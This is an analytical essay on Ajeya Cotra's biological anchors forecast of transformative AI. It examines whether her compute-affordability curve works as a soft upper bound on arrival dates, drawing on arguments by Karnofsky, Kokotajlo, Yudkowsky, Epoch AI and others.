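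Cotra's forecast of arrival still relied heavily on the 2020 method, as two of her exchanges with readers show. One was about Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind released in 2022, which showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training a smaller model on more data. Cotra took this to mean that TAI would need more data than she had thought, because she had based the model's size on the brain. A reader objected that developers could still train models the old way, so a more efficient method could only bring TAI closer. The objection seems right if the question is when TAI will arrive by any method. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model has to be as large as she had assumed.

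In the other exchange, a reader pointed out that Cotra's new forecast slowed abruptly, with the probability rising by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that AI companies were increasing their spending quickly because they had started from a low level. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and could not keep increasing that amount at the same rate. The same budget limits thus shaped both her arrival forecast and the affordability curve.

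In a later online comment, Cotra estimated a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for the arrival of an AI system considerably less capable than the 2020 report had required. These probabilities are about five times those on the original curve, which gives about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032, but the ratio is an unreliable measure of how much her view of arrival changed. The curve shows when the training becomes affordable, and a working system might take several more years, so her probability of arrival could have risen more than fivefold. It could also have risen less, because the later estimates are for a less demanding milestone.

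Ajeya Cotra's predictions for the end of 2025 covered benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, the risk categories that OpenAI uses for its models and public interest in AI, but not affordability or TAI. She reviewed them when she published her predictions for the end of 2026, which include some milestones much closer to TAI. She gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all AI research and development, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that an AI system would be able to outperform the best human expert in every field at similar cost and speed. She thought it most likely that nothing so extreme would happen in 2026.

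The predictions for 2026, which also cover revenue and public opinion, include no new median for TAI and no estimate of when anyone could afford to train it. The 10% prediction is the closest to a forecast of arrival, because she said in 2022 that automating AI research would be enough to bring about TAI. That year she also gave a probability of about 10% for TAI by 2026, but that forecast covered more than four years, while the new one covered a single year.

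### How well her words support each reading

Cotra's text makes clear that the curve gives the probability that training TAI is affordable by a given year. Calling 2052 the model's median date for the arrival of TAI therefore misstates what she calculated.

In 2020, Cotra thought there was about a 50% chance of TAI by about 2050. She offered this as a central estimate of arrival in the report, repeated it to Filan, and confirmed in 2022 that it had been close to her overall view. That forecast has less support than the curve, because it also depends on corrections that she never quantified.

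The soft upper bound has less support in Cotra's own writing. Karnofsky has good grounds for saying she thought the median was probably too late for structural reasons, because she argued this herself. But she also gave counterarguments and declined to call the numbers conservative. Treating 2052 as an upper bound means accepting her argument about cheaper routes while giving less weight than she did to the distortions in the other direction.

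## Why call the result a soft upper bound?

The soft upper bound is based on Cotra's argument that if training one enormous model would work, TAI should exist within some years of somebody being able to afford it, and sooner if somebody finds a cheaper way.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. The big model path would work. A project that bought the required computation could train a transformative model with it.
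2. Somebody would pay for the computation once it was affordable.
3. The project would have everything else it needed, such as data and training environments, within some number of years. This delay is the lag.
4. Any other path to TAI can only bring arrival forward.

Each path has its own affordability date and its own lag, and TAI arrives by whichever path finishes first:

arrival date = minimum over all paths of (affordability date + lag)

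The smallest number in a list cannot be larger than any other number in it, so:

arrival date ≤ (affordability date of the big model path) + (its lag)

Suppose the big model path becomes affordable in 2052 and has a lag of six years. TAI then arrives by 2058. A different approach that would succeed in 2040 moves the date up to 2040, but one that would succeed only in 2075 doesn't change it.

The bound is therefore the affordability date plus the lag. The lag would be zero only if a project had its data, environments and staff ready on the day it could pay for the computation. A well-run project might shorten the lag by preparing some of this while prices were still falling.

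The second premise is already part of Cotra's definition of affordability, which requires a willing buyer. The fourth is close to arithmetic, although it treats the date of each path as fixed, and the paths compete for money and researchers. If investors put most of their money into a cheaper approach that then failed, the big run might be delayed. Still, most of the doubt concerns the first and third premises. If the big model path cannot produce TAI at all, its lag is infinite and there is no upper bound.

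The bound is soft because nobody knows when the computation will become affordable or how long the rest will take. The argument can therefore show only that late arrival is unlikely.

### Bounds on compute, dates and probabilities

"Upper bound" can refer to the amount of computation or to the date, and the bound on the date implies a lower bound on probability:

- **Computation.** The cheapest way to develop TAI needs no more FLOP than the big model path does.
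- **Date.** TAI arrives no later than the affordability date of the big model path plus its lag.
- **Probability.** The chance that TAI exists by a given year is at least as high as the chance that a project has completed the big model path by then.

If the forecast's dates are too late, its probabilities are too low. So when Cotra says her probabilities "should be underestimates", she is also saying that her dates should be upper bounds.

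Turning a bound on computation into a date requires forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms. The superforecasters' economic inputs moved Cotra's median by about 40 years without changing the training requirement. Someone who is sure that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for TAI can still be decades wrong about when a project will buy that much.

### An illustration with made-up numbers

The numbers below show how the premises combine. Only the first comes from Cotra's forecast. Suppose there is:

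- a 50% chance that the computation for the big model path is affordable by 2052;
- an 80% chance that the path works;
- a 75% chance that its lag is under ten years.

If these are independent of each other, the chance of getting TAI by 2062 through the big model path is:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.30

The true figure would be slightly higher, because this calculation leaves out cases such as a run that becomes affordable in 2055 and has a lag of five years. But that figure is still well below 50%, even with ten years added to the median.

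To bring the total to 50%, other paths must add 20 percentage points, and they can add them only in the 70% of cases where the big model path has not succeeded. If their success is independent of the big model path, they need about a 29% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.70) of succeeding by 2062.

The answer depends a great deal on the two made-up probabilities:

| Path works | Lag under ten years | TAI by 2062 through the big model path | Chance the other paths need for a total of 50% |
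|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 43% | 13% |
| 80% | 75% | 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 43% |

Someone who is confident in the big model path can base their forecast almost entirely on it. A sceptic can still reach even odds by 2062, but mostly because of a separate forecast about other methods, which depends little on evidence from brains and evolution.

Independence is also a generous assumption. Cheap computation helps nearly every approach to AI, and if intelligence is harder to produce than expected, that probably hurts every approach. The other paths would then tend to succeed in the same cases as the big model path, where they add nothing to the total probability. In the extreme case, they succeed whenever the big model path does, and they need a 50% chance of their own instead of 29%.

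Cotra's curve already includes a probability, 10% at first, that a transformative model needs more computation than any anchor suggests, and she assumed that in those cases there would be no TAI this century. If the 80% is also meant to cover that possibility, the calculation lowers the result twice for the same reason.

One way to avoid this is to keep the 50% and use the 80% only for other failures, where a project buys as much computation as the anchors imply is needed and the method still doesn't work. The other is to take the reserve out of the curve. If we ignore that Cotra let the reserve shrink over time, 50% becomes 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or about 56%. The big model path then gives 33% by 2062, and the other paths need only 25%.

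### Karnofsky's case for bounding

Karnofsky wrote his 2021 post on bounding for sceptics of the framework, and he began by agreeing with most of their criticisms. He thought Cotra mostly agreed with him about her report's weaknesses and its best use, so he wasn't proposing a new interpretation.

He conceded that nobody is likely to develop TAI in the way the model assumes. He expected companies to find uses for narrow systems first, as they already had for translation and search. These uses would attract money and attention, and produce data on how people work with AI. Larger size and better design would gradually let the systems take on broader tasks. Eventually some combination of them would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without any single "master run".

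He also conceded that computation is probably not the only major obstacle. A project has to set up training so that an AI model can attempt the important task a huge number of times, which may be prohibitively difficult for tasks such as scientific research. Some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error at all. But a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could make most of the computation unnecessary. He found it very easy to imagine TAI arriving much earlier or much later than the biological anchors model implies, for reasons the model leaves out.

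He contrasted this with climate models. As he understood it, climate scientists try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, make a best guess for each, and combine the guesses to try to pinpoint the temperature, though they may get it wrong. Cotra left out factors that anybody could name in advance and that were almost certain to matter, so it would be a mistake to read her median as the most likely year for TAI.

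Karnofsky thought the model was still good enough to support statements of the form "it would be surprising if TAI had not arrived by this year". He gave probabilities for three years, along with the range of other people's answers that he could sympathise with:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
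| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

His main reason for the 2060 figure was how much computation would be affordable by then. A project could train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. He described this as "swimming in compute". He also gave weight to the fact that researchers would have 40 years to improve algorithms and businesses would have 40 years to collect data. Roughly the same time had passed since the release of the Apple IIe, a popular home computer of the 1980s.

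According to the model, by 2100 a project could afford to run as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. Researchers would also have had 80 years to solve everything else, longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he was writing.

Karnofsky adjusted the 2060 figure for the burden of proof. On most topics, he would translate "I would be mildly surprised if this didn't happen" into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50%.

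### Judgement on both sides of the range

Karnofsky's probabilities cannot be read off Cotra's curve. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets out the results of her three spreadsheets, which can be compared with his ranges:

| | Cotra, conservative | Cotra, best guess | Cotra, aggressive | Karnofsky's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% | 10% to 50% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 33% to 90% |

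Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036 below 10%, although Cotra's conservative inputs give 2%. He thought the model slightly understated the case for early TAI because profitable AI products could attract investment, which would speed up progress in chips and algorithms and lead to more profitable products.

Karnofsky could sympathise with someone who put the probability of TAI by 2100 at one in three, although even the conservative inputs give 60%. His own estimate of two in three is also below Cotra's best guess of 80%. If her curve were a strict lower bound on the probability of TAI, nobody could consistently accept it and give a lower figure. Karnofsky could, because he was allowing for obstacles other than computation and for the burden of proof. In effect, he used the curve as evidence for a bound and then decided how strong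 the bound was.

The argument from the big model path gives only an upper bound on the arrival date. TAI could come earlier, so the argument cannot show that a probability of 60% or 70% by 2036 is too high. Karnofsky gave three other reasons for the 50% limit for 2036. First, if TAI requires training on long tasks, there probably won't be enough affordable computation by then. Second, even with enough computation, 15 years might be too short to assemble the data and environments. Third, researchers might discover a completely different approach that avoids both problems, but he saw no particular reason to expect this within 15 years.

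The first two reasons apply only to the big model path and similar paths. Since TAI arrives by whichever path is fastest, these reasons rule out early arrival only if every other path is also slow. The limit therefore depends heavily on the third reason, which nothing in Cotra's spreadsheet supports.

Karnofsky acknowledged in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the framework gives somebody who expects TAI soon for unrelated reasons no positive argument for changing their mind. He said his case against such people would mostly be that they lacked strong arguments and had a burden of proof to meet. This is a much weaker basis than the one he had for 2060. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 criticism that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" applied to the median as a prediction of arrival, not as an upper bound.

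The wide ranges suited Karnofsky's purpose. He wanted to know how seriously to take the idea that TAI could make this the most important century in history. That depends on whether the chance of TAI by 2100 is closer to 5% or 65%, and hardly at all on whether TAI arrives in 2045 or 2055.

### A trillion times more computation

How firm the bound is depends largely on how likely it is that an enormous amount of computation would be enough. For Karnofsky's readers who want more on the intuition behind "swimming in compute", there is a thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), a philosopher then studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagined that a "Compute Fairy" visited the Earth in 2016 and made every computer a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude, or OOMs) faster, with memory and bandwidth to match.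 Researchers then had until the end of 2020 to see what they could build.

In reality, the largest training runs at the end of that period used around 10^23 FLOP. In the thought experiment they use 10^35. Kokotajlo described five projects that could make use of this:

- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain. It learns to play all 30,000 or so games in the Steam online store, and also learns to predict text, images and video.
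- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10^17 parameters. Many copies work together like a bureaucracy, in which some break a task into parts and others do the parts or combine the results. The developers run 50,000 of these bureaucracies, keep the best, and repeat the process.
- **Crystal Nights** is an attempt to evolve intelligence in a simulated world.
- **Skunkworks** is an automated engineering department, which generates designs, tests them in detailed simulations and improves the best ones.
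- **Neuromorph** is a search that starts from a simulated brain. The developers scan a real brain as well as they can, fill in the missing details at random, and look for variations that learn to do something intelligent.

The budget is too small to repeat evolution in full. Cotra had estimated that this would take 10^41 FLOP, so Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution was. Kokotajlo thought this might be possible, since the developers could start with large-brained land animals instead of primitive ones, make big brains need few resources to maintain, and select directly for intelligence. Neuromorph just fits within the budget, because simulating a brain for a year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so the developers can run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

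Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that at least one project of this general kind would produce TAI. He answered 90%, and would have answered 99% if he had ignored other people's opinions and the possibility that he had overlooked something.

In Cotra's model, the question is how probable it is that the 2020 training requirement is 10^35 FLOP or less. Her median is roughly 10^35, so she would have answered about 50%. With her economic inputs, a requirement of that size becomes affordable in about 2050. Accepting Kokotajlo's 90% would raise the probability that the computation is affordable by then from about 50% to about 90%, which would make the upper bound much firmer.

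It would also move the median. Kokotajlo worked through the case of somebody who answers 80%. Suppose this person keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution below 10^35 FLOP but scales it up to contain 80% of the probability instead of 50%. Every probability in that range rises by a factor of 1.6. The cumulative probability shortly after 2040 rises from 30% to 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier.

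The thought experiment improves on the anchors by counting several methods at once. If each of the five projects had an independent 37% chance of success, there would be a 90% chance that at least one succeeded. But the projects are unlikely to be independent. Four depend at least partly on training or searching for neural networks, so several could fail for the same reason if such systems lack something important.

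Kokotajlo later listed ways the extra computation might not be enough. He gave about a 20% chance that language models' steady improvement with scale would level off within the next six orders of magnitude. In that case, he thought Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, OmegaStar might fail too, and the other three would be less affected.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Neuromorph in the comments. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a similar search for a worm would cost about $3. As far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a simulated worm as capable as a real one. Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph did not need to copy any particular brain, and that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron because evolution could specialise each of their few cells. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300. He expected the developers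 to find that they had left too many details unspecified, and to run out of computation while searching the possibilities.

The objection seems strong against Neuromorph. The wider problem it illustrates is that Kokotajlo described how each project would use its budget but left readers to judge what the resulting system could do. He acknowledged that he had not properly argued that any of these systems would be transformative. His 90% is useful mainly because other people can replace it with their own number and see how the forecast changes.

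### A bound from predicting human text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, looked for an upper bound on training computation without reference to the brain. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach. It starts from language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

Their central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, even after reading them in full. The model must then be at least roughly as good at writing papers as the scientists it imitates. If the papers need real discoveries to pass, the model can do research.

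Perfect imitation of a human is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play Go brilliantly while playing very differently from any human. The computation required for imitation is therefore an upper bound on the computation required for competence.

The estimate has three steps. The first uses a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

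L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because human writing is not completely predictable.

The second step converts loss into something easier to interpret. The difference L − E measures how much evidence an average token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. As the model improves, each token gives less away, and the judge has to read more of them. Human judges are slower than the ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor:

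tokens needed to identify the model ≈ (slowdown × evidence required) ÷ (L − E)

In the third step, the forecaster chooses how long the model must go undetected and uses the scaling law to work out how much computation that takes. Epoch AI based this length on scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, and allowed for a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Its central estimate of the slowdown was about 53.

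The result is extremely sensitive to that length. With the central values of α and β, a model needs about three million times more computation to go undetected for ten times as long. The range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens alone therefore covers about 13 orders of magnitude in computation. Using the middle of each range gives very roughly 10^35 FLOP, close to the median of Cotra's distribution. Although the two methods are very different, with ranges this wide their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

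A clear advantage of the Direct Approach is that people can test parts of it. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers read a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% confident whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would give the slowdown factor. Researchers could also use the method to predict how much computation it takes to master chess or Go, then compare the predictions with what chess and Go programs actually used. As of 2023, nobody had done these tests.

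It also shares the first premise of Cotra's argument. The scaling law must hold over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has observed, for scientific reasoning as well as for ordinary internet text. If the law breaks down, the bound fails, even though the bound doesn't rely on biology.

Epoch AI then combined the method with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when TAI would arrive. To do this, it had to turn the upper bound into a central estimate of the computation needed. It judged that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models of this kind remained the dominant approach to AI. It therefore moved every value closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying the value's distance from that figure, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. For example, a bound of 10^35 FLOP becomes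 an estimate of about 10^32 FLOP.

The model gave a median of 2029, with a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. These dates are no longer upper bounds, because Epoch AI had deliberately lowered the requirement. They also include no lag, since TAI arrives in the model as soon as available computation exceeds the requirement. Epoch AI presented the dates as the prediction of a well-informed extrapolation of trends, and warned readers not to take them as the authors' overall view of when TAI would arrive.

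## Does the bound hold if current methods cannot produce transformative AI?

The upper bound fails if nothing like today's machine learning can produce TAI. Yudkowsky raised this objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. He mostly attacks the median as a forecast, but one exchange is about the upper bound.

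The OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation at least sets an upper limit on how much computation human-level intelligence could require. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the architecture can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a GPT model scaled to the size Cotra estimated, and trained with the techniques of the day, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It would behave as he imagined a future GPT-4 would, "but not much better".

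Yudkowsky's precedent was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Moravec had no way of knowing that the field would come to rely on a training phase that needs far more computation than running the finished program. In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec's basic mistake was to assume that a known amount of computation would produce a known result.

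Moravec's example is a reason to doubt upper bounds as well as forecasts. Another character in the dialogue turns his estimate into a range and suggests that AGI would be hard to avoid once supercomputers reached 10^19 operations per second, a million times Moravec's figure. By 2021, ten of Google's large clusters of AI chips could together reach that speed, and there was still no AGI. Cotra included the training compute that Moravec left out, but her premise that the big model path would work could still fail because of another requirement that nobody has thought of.

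### How close to GPT the method has to be

Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT architecture would probably not produce TAI, but wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that "something not too far off would be a strong contender". He also counted on decades of further research, as he did when arguing that the forecast gives an upper bound. He thought it was odd to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He suggested that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress.

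Cotra's definition of the training requirement also leaves room for new ideas. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, she defined the computation a task requires in a given year by imagining a team of good researchers, about as large as the one that built the Go program AlphaGo. The team starts work that year with as much money as it wants, possibly more than exists in the world, and has roughly two to five years. The requirement is the computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan it could come up with in that time. A requirement for 2020 can therefore include methods nobody invented until 2025.

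This partly answers a test Yudkowsky had proposed. If better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two to three years, he argued, then the techniques of 2006 should match the AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computation. He thought this was absurd, because researchers in 2006 could not train very deep networks properly with any amount of computation. Cotra's imaginary team would have had several years to solve that problem. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more computation, though she wasn't sure how much more.

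Other commenters disagreed about whether research keeps up with hardware in this way. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computation has driven more AI progress than human effort has, partly because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that each algorithm works well over a certain range of computation and then gives steeply diminishing returns, but that progress continues because researchers find a new algorithm with a larger range. On this view, GPT could saturate as Yudkowsky expected without breaking the bound, because a new algorithm would replace it.

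Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubted that the relationship between computation and performance would stay smooth across very different algorithms. If modern networks stopped improving, their successors might need a completely different amount of computation, and Cotra's estimates for brain-sized networks would no longer apply.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised Cotra, compared the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with a much later program. With modern algorithms, somebody could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation than the winner did, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousand times. However, the old algorithms could not reach the standard of 2015 at any practical scale, which supports Yudkowsky's worry about scaling up a fixed method. The comparison also supports Karnofsky's reply,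 since chess programmers did find better methods as their hardware improved, but chess is a narrow problem with a clear measure of success.

### A different machine with different costs

Yudkowsky's second objection was that Cotra's parameters might not describe the first system that succeeds. He expected her estimates of its speed, size and training data to be "wildly inapplicable" and thought that an important part of the system might not be a neural network.

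Yudkowsky compared computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he thought comparing their computation was worthless for the same reason. Karnofsky replied that he would take an analysis of watts seriously if AI improved steadily as its power supply grew, if that supply were only now approaching the brain's, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions.

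The second objection weakens the median as a forecast of arrival more than it weakens the upper bound. If the first successful system looks nothing like Cotra's model but costs less, the bound still holds. If it costs more, the bound fails only if the big model path has also failed, which is the first objection.

Yudkowsky had his OpenPhil character raise a related problem. If training very large models would produce transformative AI, Cotra's distribution is a soft upper bound, and methods that need less compute make it predictably too late. If it wouldn't, the distribution is neither an upper bound nor predictably too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He thought that biological estimates provided very little information about timing and, for separate reasons, that Cotra's dates were too late.

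His main reason was that knowledge accumulates. He argued that three decades is long enough for an intensively researched field to find something better than gradient descent on enormous networks, and that developers have a strong incentive to look. But Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that the need for a new paradigm could also delay TAI past the supposed bound. Deep learning might prove unable to produce AGI, and the missing insight might take decades or centuries. Or the next paradigm might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec imagined.

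### Evolution as an upper bound

An upper bound can be true but almost uninformative. Yudkowsky recalled that in about 2006 someone on the internet calculated that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky dismissed the figure at the time, years before anyone knew that gradient descent would succeed. Re-running evolution appealed to people because it required no understanding of how to design a mind, so he expected anyone who learned something about the problem to find a method that needed less computation.

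Go is a more extreme case. A program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game. The compute needed for that search is a valid upper bound on the compute needed to play well, but it would have been useless for predicting AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested that people who insist on biological anchors should use both the compute that evolution used and the compute needed to run one brain. He estimated that the discovery of gradient descent had already lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude from the first anchor towards the second. He expected further discoveries to keep lowering it, but advised against trying to predict how fast.

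Karnofsky thought the evolution estimate was relevant even if it was a poor median, because humans can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He suspected that the person in 2006 had also meant it as a soft upper bound. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objected that this assumes the point in dispute. The commenter argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligent designs in very different ways, so anyone drawing conclusions about one from the other has to show that the two searches are connected.

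One reply was that the connection is obvious, because researchers can study brains and have partly modelled deep learning on them. Another was that one process can differ from another and still need no more computation. This second reply seems right for an upper bound, which requires much less similarity than a central estimate does.

Kosoy stated the condition more exactly in her exchange with Xu. If human researchers can find any algorithm that evolution could, and they quickly discover the best one for whatever computation they have, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation as biology used, or sooner if biology's algorithm was inefficient. The bound fails if evolution found an algorithm that human researchers would keep missing.

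Evolution is also hard to use as a last resort because nobody knows how detailed a simulation of it would have to be. The commenter who questioned the connection accepted that a full simulation would give an upper bound. But Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves out the bodies and surroundings that affected which nervous systems were selected, so re-running evolution could take much more compute.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, criticizes the same estimate for a different reason. Over 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms, whose individual nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. The essay treats this as a sign that the method was detached from reality. This is a fair criticism of a central estimate, but including irrelevant computation in an upper bound only makes the bound looser.

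The evolution anchor's bound is already very loose. Even if prices and algorithms follow Cotra's trends, this anchor gives only about a 50% chance that the computation will be affordable this century. Someone who accepts the bound for this anchor alone can therefore infer something about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2100, but almost nothing about whether it will arrive by 2050.

### If computation stops getting cheaper

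The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism in 2022. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, Cotra's model essentially rested on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue indefinitely. If it does, people will eventually have enough computation for any method, however absurd. The forecast then depends mostly on the trend and little on the biology.

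A rough calculation with Cotra's inputs shows how much depends on computation becoming cheaper. Suppose its price never falls below the level she first expected for 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP. By 2050, her spending ceiling allows a training run of about $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10^29 FLOP. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms can make that equivalent to at most a thousand times more, or 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The anchor's median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 150 times more than that. Economic growth raises the spending ceiling by 2100, but the run is still about 35 times too small. In 2022 Cotra corrected her price by a factor of almost ten, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

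The trend might end because chip factories are becoming so expensive. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. A factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Factories would become hard to pay for much earlier, since one would already cost about $3 trillion in 2050.

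Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered nostalgebraist in 2026. He considered the continuation of Moore's Law one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and thought the model was still useful for calculating a date given that assumption. He added that AGI now seemed likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, so the assumption had not mattered much. He accepted nostalgebraist's broader point that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, although the guess that mattered most turned out to be the rate of algorithmic progress.

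The comparison with a meteor understates the chance that computing prices stop falling. A devastating impact in the next few decades is very unlikely, but many people in the chip industry could imagine prices levelling off by 2050. Alexander's second point is stronger, but it helps only if TAI arrives early. People need an upper bound mainly in case current progress disappoints, and then the price of computation in the 2040s matters a great deal.

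Nostalgebraist's criticism concerns the affordability date, which could be delayed into the next century. It does not dispute any of the bound's four premises, which apply to that date.

### What happened to the saturation guess

AI systems have continued to improve since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but a 20% cut would still leave GPT-5's figure about 49 times GPT-4's.

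This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky's guess, which was about the exact GPT architecture at the size of a brain, trained with the methods of 2021. Cotra's central estimate of that size was 300 trillion parameters, and no developer has announced a model close to it. The systems that passed GPT-4 also used new methods. From about 2024, developers made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. They also let models work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more computation each time somebody uses the model. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute, and they call the resulting systems reasoning models.

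Karnofsky's modified version of the guess matters more for the bound than the literal one. A fairly small change to the method kept progress going, as he expected and as Xu's account predicts. So the premise that the big model path would work looks more plausible than it did in 2021. This progress doesn't prove the premise, though, because a method can take AI well past GPT-4 and still level off before TAI.

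Some researchers expect current methods to fall short. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still held in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported. His view counts against a narrow version of the big model path, limited to language models and their close relatives. It counts less against Cotra's broader version, because the alternatives LeCun favours are also neural networks that learn from data. They would probably qualify as descendants of 2020 machine learning, although her estimates of how much training they need could be badly wrong.

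### Are reasoning models on the big model path?

Astral Codex Ten treats test-time compute as a "kink" in the trend, not the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Test-time compute changed something Cotra wasn't measuring, and Alexander thought its effect was probably too small to show up in a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, describing test-time compute as exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times more training computation than the one before, but the essay estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times more than GPT-4. Its detailed figures come from a chatbot's answer, so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, developers got a generation's worth of improvement partly from test-time compute, which Cotra's formula ignores.

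A commenter on the essay replied that this gave AI developers about two years of progress almost for free but could not be repeated for long, because letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also estimated that reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary pre-training, and said its early gains came easily because developers had hardly used it on language models before.

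Part of the dispute comes from Yudkowsky's own examples. He said that an improved mixture-of-experts method, which trains a network as a set of smaller specialised parts, would be a small shift within deep learning, but that even a shift that small would overturn Cotra's calculations if it cut costs faster than she had assumed. So reasoning models can belong to the same paradigm, as Alexander says, and still be an example of what Yudkowsky warned about.

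Reasoning models seem to be on the big model path as Cotra defines it. They are large neural networks trained with descendants of 2020 methods, and developers built them within about four years of 2020, which is inside the period she allowed her hypothetical team. Her formula leaves out only their test-time compute. It can account for reinforcement learning through the horizon length, which is longer for solving a whole problem than for predicting the next word. Moving from her short horizon to her medium horizon multiplies the training compute by about a thousand, which is the low end of the commenter's range for how inefficient reinforcement learning is.

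Whether reasoning models count as part of the big model path makes little difference to whether the bound holds. If they do, their success supports the premise that this path works, and if they don't, they can only make TAI arrive earlier. The classification does affect what we could learn from an early arrival, because TAI from a separate path that needs less compute would leave open whether Cotra's single enormous model would ever have worked.

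### How much of the bound survives

Whether the bound holds depends on how broadly the big model path is defined. If the path includes only a 2020 GPT made thousands of times larger, Yudkowsky's first objection is serious, and it remains unanswered because nobody has run the experiment. The objection is much weaker if the path includes any descendant of 2020 machine learning that researchers can develop over several decades, and the progress since GPT-4 is evidence against it.

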